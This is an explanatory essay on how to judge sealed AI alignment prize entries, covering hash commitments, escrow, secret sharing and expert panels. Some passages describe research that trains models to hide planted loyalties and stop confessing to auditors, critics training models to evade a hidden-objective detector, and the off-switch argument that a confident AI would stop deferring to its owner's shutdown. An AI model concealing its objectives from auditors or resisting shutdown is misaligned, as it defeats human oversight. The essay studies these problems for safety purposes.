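# Confidential judging of alignment prize entries

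## What a sealed alignment prize entry is, and why someone would want one

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. The problem arises because developers train a language model rather than write its behaviour line by line. Training adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model's outputs score well, and a model can score well for reasons its developer didn't intend. For example, a chatbot that flatters its users may earn the same ratings as one that helps them. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017), in *Announcing the AI Alignment Prize*, describe a more serious case, in which a future AI is more intelligent than any human and has goals that differ from humanity's. Alignment research ranges from theorems about idealised agents to experiments on language models.

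An alignment prize pays for a result in alignment research after someone has produced it, whereas a grant pays beforehand. The entrant is the person or team claiming the prize, the sponsor is the body that pays, and the judge decides whether the claim holds. An entry is sealed when only the entrant and the people allowed by the rules know what it contains. The sponsor must then pay, and everyone else must trust the verdict, based on an entry that few people have seen.

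### The billion-dollar question

Even for an open prize, nobody has settled what the winning result should be. In *Important, actionable research questions for the most important century*, Holden Karnofsky (2022) asks what alignment result or product would merit a $1 billion prize, a sum he meant as an illustration. He wanted a result that a sponsor could describe concretely in advance, and that would show many people how hard alignment is, improve the odds of getting aligned AI, or at least draw researchers towards more relevant work. He expected the rules to take a lot of work to draft, because they must exclude spurious wins and still make the goal clear to entrants. He also admits that he could not easily describe even a hypothetical experiment that would make him confident in a system's safety, and until someone can, a sponsor has little to write into the rules.

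Later in 2022, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about sixteen hours considering whether to help found a body to run such a prize. The findings were openly preliminary, but they again identified the lack of a billion-dollar question as the main bottleneck. Prizes of this type have tended to succeed on engineering problems with clear win conditions, such as finding a ship's longitude at sea. Alignment has no agreed win conditions, and bad ones do harm. Delaney warns in *AI safety prizes* that entrants will "Goodhart" a large prize with bad win conditions, satisfying the letter of the test while missing its purpose.

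Delaney doubts that anyone can specify a solution to alignment in enough detail for a technical prize, and suggests having a diverse panel of AI safety researchers decide instead. A grand prize, perhaps of billions of dollars, would pay out only if the panel agreed, with a high degree of certainty, that someone had solved alignment. An earlier forum post, *Convincing All Capability Researchers*, similarly required a solution that alignment researchers "can't shoot down". A commenter on that post recalled a proposal that Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two prominent researchers known to disagree, would both have to agree.

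The main objection, from the same discussion, is that the judge cannot prove a proposal will fail and the entrant cannot prove it will work. The entrant also cannot supply more detail, because the AI system in question does not exist yet. A narrower target would help, such as ELK (eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows), which had its own contest. But researchers could still dispute whether solving the narrower problem matters. Rethink Priorities adds that entrants need to know what would win, and "these five researchers think your proposal will work" does not tell them. A prize this broad probably needs a panel, but the judges then have to work out what counts as success because the rules don't specify it.

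### Contests so far have favoured openness

The organisers of past alignment prizes mostly treated publication as one of the aims. Mowshowitz and Slepnev offered $5,000 in 2017, with Christiano as final judge, and accepted only work first posted publicly during the two-month contest. Many entrants left links in the comments. AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for work on two specific problems and drew 118 submissions, and its organisers publicly described the winning entries in 2023. In September 2026, *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) announced $48,000 in awards for existing research, which Harms chose based on what he called his "single perspective".

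A contest's legal terms can also deny entrants confidentiality. Under Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest Official Rules* (2023), entrants acknowledged that submitting an essay created no confidential relationship with the sponsor. The essay had to be fit for a general audience. Entrants also gave the sponsor a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use the ideas in it, and waived any intellectual property rights that might interfere with that use.

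Even when prize entries are public, teams may keep their work secret until they enter. Delaney points out that prizes discourage teams from sharing early results, tools and failures, because a rival might use them to win, and that teams then repeat each other's work. A sealed prize would extend this secrecy past the award.

### Reasons to seal an entry

The reason most specific to this field is capability spillover, which happens when someone uses an alignment result to make AI systems more powerful, whether or not they also become safer. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, has given the fullest statement of this worry. Nate Soares (2018) explained it with two pieces of mathematics in *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*.

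One is interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound for each number instead of a single rounded value. This guarantees a limit on the rounding error but adds no speed, so publishing the method doesn't make any computer more powerful. The other is probability theory. It can't sort pictures of cats by itself, and an engineer can build a program that does so without thinking much about probability, but the theory was central to the discovery of machine learning. An alignment insight might resemble either, and Soares argued that researchers can rarely tell which at the time, because the consequences may take years to appear. He conceded that the worry is smaller if very powerful AI is close, since a new theory would then have little time to influence how developers build it. That doesn't apply to a method that works on existing models immediately.

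Misuse is a separate danger, because a published safety method is also available to the people whose work it would expose. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) shows how this could happen. The researchers built 56 language models with hidden behaviours, including secret geopolitical loyalties, as practice targets for auditors. At first the models often described their hidden behaviour when asked, so the researchers used an automated process to elicit such confessions from a model, rewrite the revealing answers, and train the targets on the edited transcripts. This made confessions much rarer and the models harder to audit. The researchers did this to make the benchmark more realistic, and they released everything. But someone who wanted to plant a hidden loyalty could try the same procedure against any detection method available to them.

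Trade secrets are another reason to seal an entry. The law protects them only while their owner keeps them secret, and a company whose alignment method also improves its products would lose money by publishing it. An essayist loses little by accepting terms like Open Philanthropy's, but a company with a valuable method could hardly accept them, however large the prize.

### MIRI's policy, and the case against it

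MIRI acted on the first of these worries in 2018, when it made its research "nondisclosed-by-default". Most results would stay inside the organisation unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. Soares gave other reasons besides spillover. Researchers who expected to publish had been avoiding ideas whose consequences they had not yet thought through, and they reported thinking more freely in closed retreats. Explaining half-formed ideas to outsiders took time, and he thought outsiders gained little from it. Delay also kept options open, such as sharing a finding with a few trusted groups first. He said he was describing his own thinking and did not expect the account to compel agreement.

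He also expected substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to recruit and assess researchers, would get less outside criticism, and would do less to speed up other people's work. The later it released a result, the less time others would have to build on it, and the more likely someone would be to waste effort rediscovering it. Donors would have trouble knowing whether the hidden work deserved their money.

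The prize sponsor has the same problem as the donors. MIRI could ask its donors to trust it, and those who didn't could give elsewhere, but a sponsor who has promised a billion dollars for a result owes the entrant a decision. MIRI's history doesn't show how to make that decision, because outsiders could assess only what MIRI chose to release.

### Theorems, algorithms, models and arguments

How much a judge can assess without exposing an entry depends on the kind of entry. A theorem comes with a proof, which a mathematician or a proof-checking program can follow line by line, and checking a proof is usually far easier than finding one. An algorithm turns inputs into outputs, so a judge can run it on chosen cases without reading it. This makes algorithms the most promising candidates for sealing, although the runs give direct evidence only about those cases.

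A trained model is a large file of numbers. The judge can run it too, but even the person who made it learns little from reading the file, and anyone who copies the file has the whole entry. An argument is prose, such as a case for why some training scheme would produce a safe system. The judge has to read it because there is nothing to run, and cannot unlearn it afterward. Several past contests asked for arguments, including AI Alignment Awards, which limited entries to 500 words.

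### The detector example

Suppose an entrant claims a secret method for telling whether someone has trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The entrant puts its accuracy at 95%, and adds that the same method would help developers train stronger models, which is the stated reason for keeping it sealed. The entry is an algorithm, and the prize is large. A verdict on it has to answer four questions:

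1. Was this the entry that the entrant submitted?
2. Does the claimed property hold?
3. Does it hold beyond the tests?
4. Is it the property that the sponsor meant to reward?

The judges need to know that the program they test is the one that was submitted. In the 2017 contest, an entrant asked whether he could keep improving his essay after the deadline, and the organisers asked him for a link to a frozen copy, to be fair to the other entrants. A sealed detector has no public link, so an entrant could submit one program in March and give the judges a better one in June, adjusted to whatever had leaked about the test.

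Whether the property holds depends on what "95% accuracy" means. If the detector is wrong about 5% of models with a hidden objective and 5% of models without one, and one model in a hundred has one, then among 10,000 models it correctly flags 95 of the 100 and wrongly flags 495 of the other 9,900. About five in six alarms are false. A program that declared every model clean would be 99% accurate on the same population but detect no hidden objectives. The judges need both error rates, and the sponsor needs to have said which one matters more.

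Results from Sheshadri and colleagues give reason to doubt that a good score will carry over to new cases. They gave an AI investigator up to ten guesses at what each of their models was hiding. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best of the added tools. The investigator was a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, and a stronger one might do better. These figures are not comparable with the entrant's 95%, because naming a behaviour is harder than answering yes or no. Success also depended on how the models were trained. The best tool reached 86.6% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confession. Its advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confession. A detector tested only on the easier group could win the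 prize and still fail on a new model.

The last question is about the specification gap, the difference between what someone tested or proved and the property the sponsor meant to reward. For example, the *AuditBench* models play a fictitious assistant with a planted quirk. The sponsor presumably cares about objectives that arise unplanned when a powerful system is trained, and a method that recognises planted quirks perfectly might miss those.

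A mathematical proof doesn't necessarily settle whether an alignment problem has been solved. AI Alignment Awards invited work on corrigibility, an AI system's openness to correction and shutdown, as an unsolved core problem. A researcher replied beneath the announcement that he considered the technical side mostly solved, and listed papers with mathematical proofs, some of them his own. Even if everyone agreed that the proofs were correct, they could still disagree about whether the theorems describe the machines they are worried about.

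### How judging can go wrong

The entrant may cheat. The detector might be a lookup table of known test models, or a person secretly typing the answers. An entrant can use the warning that publication would be dangerous to hide a fraud as well as to protect a real discovery.

Even an honest judge may leak an entry. The people best able to assess a detector often work for the companies that would profit from it. When critics questioned the credentials of the AI Alignment Awards panel, an organiser defended it by noting that one judge worked at OpenAI. Such a job helps qualify someone to judge public essays, but it creates a conflict of interest when the entry is a sealed method that trains stronger models.

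The sponsor may also want a particular answer, because it might prefer to keep the money, announce a triumph or use the method itself. Open Philanthropy used its own employees and contractors as judges for its 2023 contest, and the rules made its decisions final. Nothing suggests that it abused this position, and entrants could publish their essays and let readers judge them. The loser of a sealed contest could not do that without revealing the secret. Delaney proposes independent external judges for prizes that employees of AI companies endow, mainly to protect reputations, and the case for such judges is stronger when the entries are secret.

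Finally, everyone may be honest and still get it wrong. Several of the auditing tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tried did well when tested alone, bringing up accurate evidence of what a model was hiding. But the AI investigator often did no better with these tools, because it used them too little, could not separate the evidence from the noise, or drew the wrong conclusion. An honest judge who had tested the tools only in isolation would have passed them.

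## Fixing the entry before judging: commitments and escrow

A sealed contest can stop entrants from swapping in a better detector after the deadline by requiring a commitment, a short published fingerprint that fixes the content of a secret file without revealing it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, already publishes commitments for security flaws that Claude finds in open-source software, because criminals could exploit the details if they were published before the programs were repaired. Its public ledger listed 7,349 fingerprints by 2 November 2026. Anthropic names the affected program only after the disclosure window, the period it allows before publishing the details, has closed.

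### How a hash commitment works

A hash function, written H, turns a file of any length into a string of fixed length that looks random. The function in Anthropic's ledger, SHA-3-512, produces 512 bits, usually written as 128 characters. Changing one letter of the file changes about half of those bits. Computing the hash of a file is quick, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the file. To commit to the detector, the entrant would:

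1. pack the whole entry into one file;
2. draw a long random number r, say of 256 bits, and keep it secret along with the file;
3. compute c = H(entry, r) and publish c before the deadline;
4. later give the entry and r to the judges, who compute H(entry, r) themselves and compare the result with c.

Cryptographers call the last step "opening" the commitment. Here the entrant opens it only to the judges, so everyone else can see c but must take the judges' word that the file matched. If the entry becomes public, anyone can repeat the comparison.

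A commitment has to be hiding and binding. It is hiding if c gives an outsider no useful information about the entry. It is binding if the entrant cannot find a different entry and random number r that produce the same c. For SHA-3-512, finding two inputs with the same hash by trial would take about 2^256 attempts, which is far beyond any computer. The contest rules should name the hash function, because some older ones are no longer binding. Researchers can construct two different files with the same MD5 hash, for example. The rules should also fix the length of r. Otherwise an entrant could claim that the end of the file had been part of r.

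The random number r matters most when an outsider could guess the entry. Suppose the entrant commits to a list of which of 20 test models have a hidden objective. There are only 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible lists, and a laptop could hash them all within seconds to find the match. If the hash includes r, the guesser would also have to find r. Nobody could guess a whole program this way, but a rival with a leaked copy could use a hash made without r to confirm that the copy was genuine.

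The James Randi Educational Foundation, which offered a million dollars for proof of supernatural powers, challenged psychics to describe an object in a sealed box at its Florida office. To show that it would not switch the object, it published a homemade code of four short lines, but the code neither hid the object nor bound the foundation to it. The cryptographer Matt Blaze explains in *James Randi owes me a million dollars* that he and Jutta Degener recognised the first ten digits as the number of a dictionary. The rest pointed to a page and the entry "compact disc", which was the object in the box. The foundation had never said how to read the code, so Blaze could also make the same digits stand for the *Communist Manifesto* by counting entries differently.

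Blaze doubted that a proper cryptographic commitment would have suited that contest, because the foundation wanted to persuade the public and few people can follow the mathematics. That difficulty matters less for an alignment prize, whose sponsor can hire a cryptographer. But his example is a good reason to use a standard function and a written procedure instead of inventing a scheme.

For a prize, encrypting an entry would be a weaker choice than using a commitment, because the encrypted file contains the whole entry and anyone who gets the key can read it. Some common encryption methods also let a cheat prepare one file that opens to different texts under different keys. Encryption was enough to keep answers away from AI systems in *First Proof*, where Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) posed ten research questions in mathematics as a trial for those systems. They posted their own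 answers in encrypted form and released them on 13 February 2026, about a week after the questions.

### What an early date proves

Scientists committed to secret results long before computers. In 1610 Galileo saw that Saturn seemed to have three parts. According to Science News' *Groovy Science*, he kept this secret while he studied it further, and gave his patrons only a Latin anagram. He did the same with the phases of Venus later that year. Rutgers University's *Galileo Galilei's Anagram* explains that anyone else with a telescope might have published first, and that he wanted more time to observe.

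An anagram doesn't commit its writer to one claim, however, because the same letters can spell several sentences. The astronomer Johannes Kepler tried to solve Galileo's anagrams about Saturn and Venus and got both wrong. He read the first as a greeting to the twin sons of Mars and the second as a statement about a red spot on Jupiter. As Italian Journal's *Men Who “See” Stars* points out, later astronomers did find two moons of Mars and a red spot on Jupiter. If they had done so in Galileo's lifetime, he could have used the same anagrams to claim those discoveries too.

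The French Academy of Sciences has a more reliable method. Since 1735 it has accepted sealed envelopes, known as *plis cachetés*, from anyone who wants to record an idea without publishing it. It had received more than 18,000 by 2012, according to a history in Pour la Science (2013) by Edgardo Carosella and Pierre Buser, two heads of the commission that opens them. Under the Academy's *Règlement des plis cachetés* (2004), the secretariat writes the date and a serial number on the envelope, in a register and on the author's receipt, so an author would have to alter all three to backdate a discovery.

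A commitment also needs an independent date. Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. Outsiders who want better evidence would need an old copy of the page. A prize entrant should therefore have c dated independently, for example by a public register that the sponsor keeps or a timestamping service that signs c together with the time.

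Even a perfect date proves only that the file existed by then, not that the entrant wrote it or that the claim in it is true. In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new kind of radiation, which he called N-rays. He published 14 notes on them in the Academy's journal in 1903 and 1904. Before four of these, he had lodged a sealed envelope with a very similar title, which established his priority. But N-rays did not exist. When the American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory and secretly removed a prism that the apparatus needed, Blondlot's assistant still reported seeing the rays.

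### Committing to many variants

An entrant can also abuse commitments by making many of them. Suppose the sponsor will announce which of ten models have a hidden objective. An entrant with no method can commit to all 1,024 possible answers, each with its own random number. After the announcement, the entrant opens the correct commitment and doesn't mention the other 1,023. The opened commitment is genuine and predates the announcement, so the entrant appears to have predicted all ten results.

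The trick also works with programs. A detector that guesses at random on 20 models has about a 2% chance of getting 15 or more right. If the entrant commits to 100 such detectors that guess independently, the chance that at least one scores that high is about 88%. To keep the chance of a lucky pass below 1%, judges could set the passing score at 16 for a single detector, but would have to set it at 19 for the best of a hundred. They can only adjust the score this way if they know how many detectors the entrant committed to.

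People can produce the same distortion without meaning to cheat. Carosella and Buser report that depositors asked the Academy to open or return only a small fraction of their envelopes. Some established scientists seem to have deposited results they still doubted, then lost interest once later work confirmed or refuted them. Neither Blondlot nor his colleagues asked the Academy to open the N-ray envelopes. Anyone who judged the depositors only by the envelopes they chose to have opened would overrate them.

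To prevent selective opening, the sponsor can allow each entrant one commitment, registered under a verified identity before the test begins, and treat a failure to open it as a failed entry. The sponsor must also check for entries filed through friends or subsidiaries. If the rules permit several commitments, the judges have to count them all, including withdrawn ones. The Academy limits authors to two envelopes a year and records withdrawals in its register. Anthropic likewise keeps the hash and date of a withdrawn commitment in its ledger and marks it as withdrawn. Selective opening would do less harm in Anthropic's case, since a security flaw is real or not regardless of how many other findings the company logged. It would do much more harm when judges score a detector on a few dozen models.

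### What the entrant must deposit

A commitment fixes a file's contents and can prove its date, but it doesn't preserve the file. If the entrant loses the file, dies or refuses to cooperate, the judges have only a 128-character hash. A sealed deposit preserves the work itself. Wolfgang Doeblin, a German-born mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a sealed manuscript on random processes in February 1940 and died a few months later. The Academy opened it in 2000 with his brother's permission, and mathematicians recognised him as a pioneer.

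Software firms make such deposits, which they call escrow. A company that buys a program usually gets a version it can run but not the source code, which programmers need to repair or change the program. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the buyer may have a program that nobody can maintain. The two firms therefore sign a contract with a neutral agent. The supplier deposits the source code and updates the deposit with each new release, and the agent gives the code to the buyer only under conditions set out in the contract.

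Source code alone would not be enough for the detector, since part of its behaviour comes from training. A complete deposit would contain:

- **Code:** the detector itself, and the programs that trained and tested it.
- **Weights:** the numerical settings that training produced.
- **Data:** the examples used in training, and exact copies of any language models that the detector learned from.
- **Random seeds:** the starting values for the random choices in training, such as the order of the examples.
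- **Build instructions:** the hardware, the version of every software library, and the commands in the order in which to run them.
- **Training logs:** the dated record of each run, including the failures, which would also show how many versions the entrant had tried.

The entrant must deposit the random number r too, or nobody can match the file to the commitment.

The agent cannot tell by looking whether all this is complete. A deposit can contain a good idea and still be useless. In 1901 Charles Bertolus, from Saint-Étienne, deposited an envelope with the Academy that proposed replacing the carbon filaments in light bulbs with metals such as tungsten, which withstand higher temperatures. Tungsten bulbs later became standard, but tungsten is brittle, and Bertolus didn't explain how to make a thin wire from it, so a reader who opened the envelope in 1901 could not have built the bulb. Mass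 production began only after 1910, when an engineer at General Electric found a way to draw the metal into wire.

The escrow agent should therefore rebuild the detector on a clean computer, using only the deposit. The agent first checks the deposit against c, then installs the software, runs the detector on some sample models and compares the answers with the entrant's. Disconnecting the computer from the internet would expose a detector that relies on an outside service or on a person typing the answers. The rebuild also reveals accidental omissions, such as a file that existed only on the developer's laptop.

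Repeating the training is a stricter test because it shows that the weights came from the stated data and method. The result may not match exactly even if everyone is honest, because graphics processors can add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, and the small rounding differences accumulate. The rules need to specify how much disagreement is acceptable. If training cost millions, the agent might repeat only one stretch of it, starting from a saved intermediate version.

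The agent must see the unencrypted entry to do all of this, so the agent becomes another party that both sides must trust. Attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which software it is running, could replace part of that trust. After the rebuild, the agent can encrypt the deposit and erase the working copy, but the parties must still decide who keeps the key.

### Splitting the key

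Shamir (1979) points out in *How to Share a Secret* that a key kept in one well-guarded place is safe from thieves, but a single accident can destroy it. Extra copies protect against accidents but give thieves more places to look. His solution was to divide the key into n pieces so that any k of them recover it, while k − 1 pieces reveal nothing about it.

The method relies on the fact that three points determine a parabola, while infinitely many parabolas pass through any two points. In a 3-of-5 scheme, the person dividing the key chooses a random parabola whose value at x = 0 is the key. The five holders receive its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each.

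In a small example, the key is 9 and the random coefficients are 7 and 3, so the curve is q(x) = 9 + 7x + 3x². Shamir does the arithmetic modulo a prime number, keeping only the remainder after dividing by that prime. With the prime 23, the pieces q(1) to q(5) are 19, 12, 11, 16 and 4. The first three holders can recover the key from q(0) = 3q(1) − 3q(2) + q(3). This gives 57 − 36 + 11 = 32, which leaves a remainder of 9 when divided by 23.

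If only the first two holders cooperate, they know that the key is 21 plus the third piece, modulo 23. The third piece could be any number from 0 to 22, and each gives a different key. All 23 keys remain equally likely, so the two holders know no more about the key than an outsider does, and no amount of computing power would help them. A real scheme works the same way but uses a prime larger than any possible key.

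In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, a society of professional cryptographers, could not learn who had won its online election because it had set k too high. It had divided the key among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result, but one irretrievably lost his part (Schneier 2025, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*). The association decided to repeat the vote with a 2-of-3 scheme. Readers commenting on Schneier's post objected that two trustees could now collude, which the original arrangement was meant to prevent, and one suggested 3-of-5.

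To estimate the tradeoff roughly, suppose each holder has a 5% chance of losing their piece and a 5% chance of leaking it, independently of the others.

| Arrangement | Chance that the key is lost | Chance that the key leaks |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| Five full copies | under 0.0001% | 23% |
| 3-of-3 | 14% | 0.01% |
| 2-of-3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For a given number of holders, raising k makes a leak less likely and a loss more likely. Adding holders can reduce both risks if k rises too. Shamir recommended n = 2k − 1, which gives five holders when k is three. The key then survives the loss of any two pieces, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. A sponsor who worries more about a leak than a loss could require four of the five pieces instead. An association can repeat an election, but a lost alignment result may be impossible to recreate, and a leak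 can't be undone.

The 5% figures matter less than the assumption that the holders fail independently. Five employees of one company could all lose their pieces in the same office fire, or hand them over under the same order from management. For the detector, the holders might be the entrant, the sponsor, the escrow agent and two unconnected institutions in different countries. Even together, the entrant and the sponsor could not open the deposit or stop the other three from opening it.

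Whoever divides the key still sees all of it and could hand out pieces that don't fit together, although later versions of the scheme let holders check their pieces against each other. Anyone who combines three pieces also sees the key, so Shamir imagined a device that rebuilds it for a single use and then destroys it. He also suggested giving the holders new pieces from a different random curve that hides the same key, so that a thief who stole two old pieces cannot combine them with a new one. This would help protect an entry that must stay sealed for years.

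## Expert panels under secrecy

With a commitment and a complete deposit, the sponsor knows which entry to judge but still needs someone to judge it. The simplest way is to show the secret entry to a few experts and publish only their conclusion. For a written argument, this is the only way. Everyone else then has to trust that the experts were competent and honest, and the entrant has to trust them to keep the entry secret.

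### Choosing the judges

The experts on an alignment problem may be few and know each other well. AI Alignment Awards had four judges, including Nate Soares of MIRI. A machine learning researcher skimmed their publication records and counted a single first-author paper at a top conference among the four. The researcher expected them to judge well, but thought outsiders would see a community with hundreds of thousands of dollars to spend and no senior scientist willing to take part. Another critic thought the combination of large sums, subjective criteria and a small circle of judges would look suspicious even if the decisions were fair.

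The organisers replied that few people had thought hard about the contest's two problems. One judge had led the first paper on goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Soares had led a foundational paper on corrigibility. The organisers also thought that nobody had defined the problems well enough for the precise scoring the critics preferred. Readers could at least compare the judges' choices with the public descriptions of the winning entries, but in a sealed contest they would have little evidence besides the judges' names.

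The sponsor can widen the pool of possible judges by looking for different kinds of expertise. For the detector, it could combine an alignment researcher with a statistician, an engineer who trains large models and a security specialist who is used to fooling detectors. It could also let the entrant strike a few names from the list, as lawyers do with jurors, but not choose the panel.

Conflict-of-interest rules need to apply before anyone reads the entries. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, ran the ELK contest in 2022. *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people in that round and awarded $70,000 to eight people. ARC would have paid Holden Karnofsky another $15,000, but he was ineligible because he sat on its board. A sealed prize needs to be as strict with its judges, and to ask about their employers, investments and current research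 as well as their ties to the sponsor.

### Reading and attacking the entry

Each judge signs a secrecy agreement before seeing the entry. The agreement should forbid judges from disclosing or using the entry, because a judge who builds the method into an employer's product harms the entrant even without disclosing it. It should also settle what judges may say in public, and whom they may tell if they find that the entry is dangerous or fraudulent. If a judge is already working on something similar, the entrant may later accuse them of theft. The judge could publish a cryptographic commitment to their own notes before reading the entry, to be able to prove later what they already knew.

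The judges then read the entry in a room the escrow agent controls, on computers with no network connection, and leave their notes behind. This makes it hard to copy a file of weights, but a judge can still remember an idea, and the detector's central idea may fit in one sentence. An AI model might do some of the reading instead, inside a secure enclave, a part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read.

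Judges will need to question the entrant, preferably in writing, so that they can go back to an answer that doesn't settle the point. Some questions will lead the entrant to change the entry. If the entrant fixes a bug, for example, the repaired detector is a new file and needs a new commitment and deposit.

The panel should also assign one person, the critic, to try to disprove the claim. The critic would know fully how the detector works and would train models with hidden objectives meant to escape it. The sponsor can pay the critic extra for each failure the other judges can reproduce, so that merely expressing doubt earns no bonus.

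ARC's own work on ELK followed a similar pattern. A builder proposes a way to train a model to report what it knows. A breaker then describes a situation in which the trained model would still mislead people. One plausible counterexample is enough to make the builder revise the proposal. ARC planned to publish summaries of the contest proposals along with their counterexamples.

A forum commenter suggested turning this pattern into a tournament for judging proposals for safe AI. In each round, the organisers would form groups of three, each with a builder, a breaker and a judge to moderate. Each judge would watch several groups, then rank the builders and breakers separately, so breakers would compete with each other rather than with the builder in their group. The commenter preferred written, anonymous debates, partly to keep the judges impartial and partly so that nobody would know who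 had lost.

A sponsor could use such a tournament on public proposals to find a good critic. Running it on the sealed entry would be much riskier, because six rounds with a new breaker and a new judge each time would show the detector to 12 people. If each independently had a 5% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be 46%. A tournament also only ranks proposals, and the best one may still not work.

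### When experts dispute a refutation

A critic is useful only if the panel can tell when an attack has succeeded, and alignment researchers have sometimes disagreed about that for years. One example concerns the off-switch problem, which is how to build an AI system that lets people turn it off even though it can't achieve its goal while off. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote a paper that proposes making the system uncertain about what people want and having it learn their wishes from their behaviour. If someone reaches for the switch, the system infers that it was about to do something unwanted.

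Suppose the system estimates that its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Going ahead is then worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it leaves the switch to the owner, and the owner knows which case is true, the owner will allow a good plan and stop a bad one, so this option is worth 6 on average, the most of the three.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others object that this reason for waiting fades as the system learns. Once it is 99.99% sure that the plan is good, waiting is worth 9.999 and going ahead is worth 9.998, so even a tiny loss from delay makes it better to ignore the owner. This would be harmless if the system were right, but if its designers made a mistake in how it infers wishes from behaviour, it could become equally sure of something false and have no reason to let anyone correct it. A defender can answer that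 the designers should start it with a range of possible wishes wide enough that it never becomes certain of the wrong ones, though critics doubt that anyone knows how to do this.

A researcher who had discussed the matter with Russell reported that Yudkowsky's side believed it had refuted the proposal and that Russell disagreed. Both sides could read the whole paper, so secrecy did not cause the disagreement, and more reading time would probably not have ended it. A panel's verdict might have depended on who chose its members. If judges split like this over a sealed entry, they should publish the assumption that divides them. In the off-switch case, the disputed assumption would be that designers can make the range of possible wishes wide enough.

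### The verdict, and a check on it

Each judge should write down an opinion before the panel meets. Otherwise, a confident colleague may sway judges who have not yet formed their own. The final record should include any dissent and the reasons for it.

Judges can explain a verdict to the public without describing the entry. They can state the exact claim they tested, what they were allowed to examine, how long they had and which kinds of attack the critic tried. They can also report how close the entry came to failing and how many of them disagreed with the result. But some details would help an attacker. If the critic beat the detector by using a particular training method, publishing that method would teach others to evade the detector. The panel can put such details in a sealed annex, leave the annex with the escrow agent and publish its hash.

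Entrants who distrust the judges may want a second opinion. In 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views about the future of AI. In *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, Beckstead and colleagues (2022) conceded that entrants might doubt the fund's impartiality, because it had spent tens of millions of dollars in the field and might not want to hear that this was a mistake. The fund therefore arranged for a forecasting company to choose a panel of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events, to review some of the entries independently. If the panel favoured an entrant whom the fund had turned down for one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. It would make at most one such payment for each of its three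 main questions.

This check let the forecasters rescue a rejected entry but not block an award. An undeserved award might be the worse mistake for an alignment prize, because developers might then rely on a method that fails. The forecasters would also review only entries with many votes or nominations. The fund accepted private entries from people who thought publication too dangerous, but forum readers could not have voted for those. The fund also declined to explain individual refusals.

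The fund never showed how well the scheme would work, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the contest closed. The fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead wrote that the prizes would very probably go unpaid. An entrant who hands over a valuable secret has good reason to ask the sponsor to put the prize money in escrow too.

### The Skipjack review

In 1993 the US government used a secret panel to win trust for Skipjack, a cipher it wanted the public to use but would not let them see. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, had designed it. Skipjack came inside a tamper-resistant component called the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls but allowed the police to decrypt them. Two escrow agents each held part of every chip's key and would release their parts for an authorised wiretap. Critics suspected that the cipher might also contain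 a hidden weakness.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited 11 outside experts to examine the cipher. They had to obtain a security clearance, and could publish their findings but not how the cipher worked. *Critics Belittle Data Security Probe* (Gomes, 1993) reports that six declined. A prize sponsor that imposes strict terms on judges may likewise lose many of the people it wants. One of the five who accepted, David Maher, worked for AT&T, and during the review he kept working on an AT&T telephone device that used the chip.

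*SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993) describes how five reviewers evaluated the SKIPJACK cipher. They first met from 21 to 23 June, worked separately, met again for three days in July and dated their report 28 July. The cipher's designer explained every feature to them, and NSA staff helped program and run their tests. The reviewers acknowledged that a full evaluation would take many years of work, so they concentrated on how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher and added some tests of their own.

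The reviewers checked whether the cipher's output looked random and whether certain keys were weak. They also considered differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how a small change in a message changes its encrypted form, and concluded that it would be no faster than trying every key. One reviewer, Dorothy Denning, took suggestions for tests from Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer who was not on the panel. The critic in a prize contest could collect ideas for attacks from outsiders in the same way, without showing them the entry.

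The panel found no significant risk that anyone could break Skipjack by a shortcut. Trying every key would also take too long. A Skipjack key had 24 more bits than a key for DES, the standard cipher of the time, so there were 2^24 times as many keys to try. If the cost of computing halved every 18 months, it would take 24 halvings, or 36 years, for the cost of an attack on Skipjack to fall to that of an attack on DES in 1993. The panel added that the cipher's strength did not depend on keeping it secret.

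Gomes reported that NIST had asked for individual findings, but the reviewers agreed at their first meeting to combine their evaluations into one report. Readers therefore could not tell whether any reviewer had been less sure than the others. The report covered only the cipher, and the panel promised another on the rest of the system. Jim Bidzos, whose company sold a competing product, had already complained that there were "a million other places" to tamper with messages.

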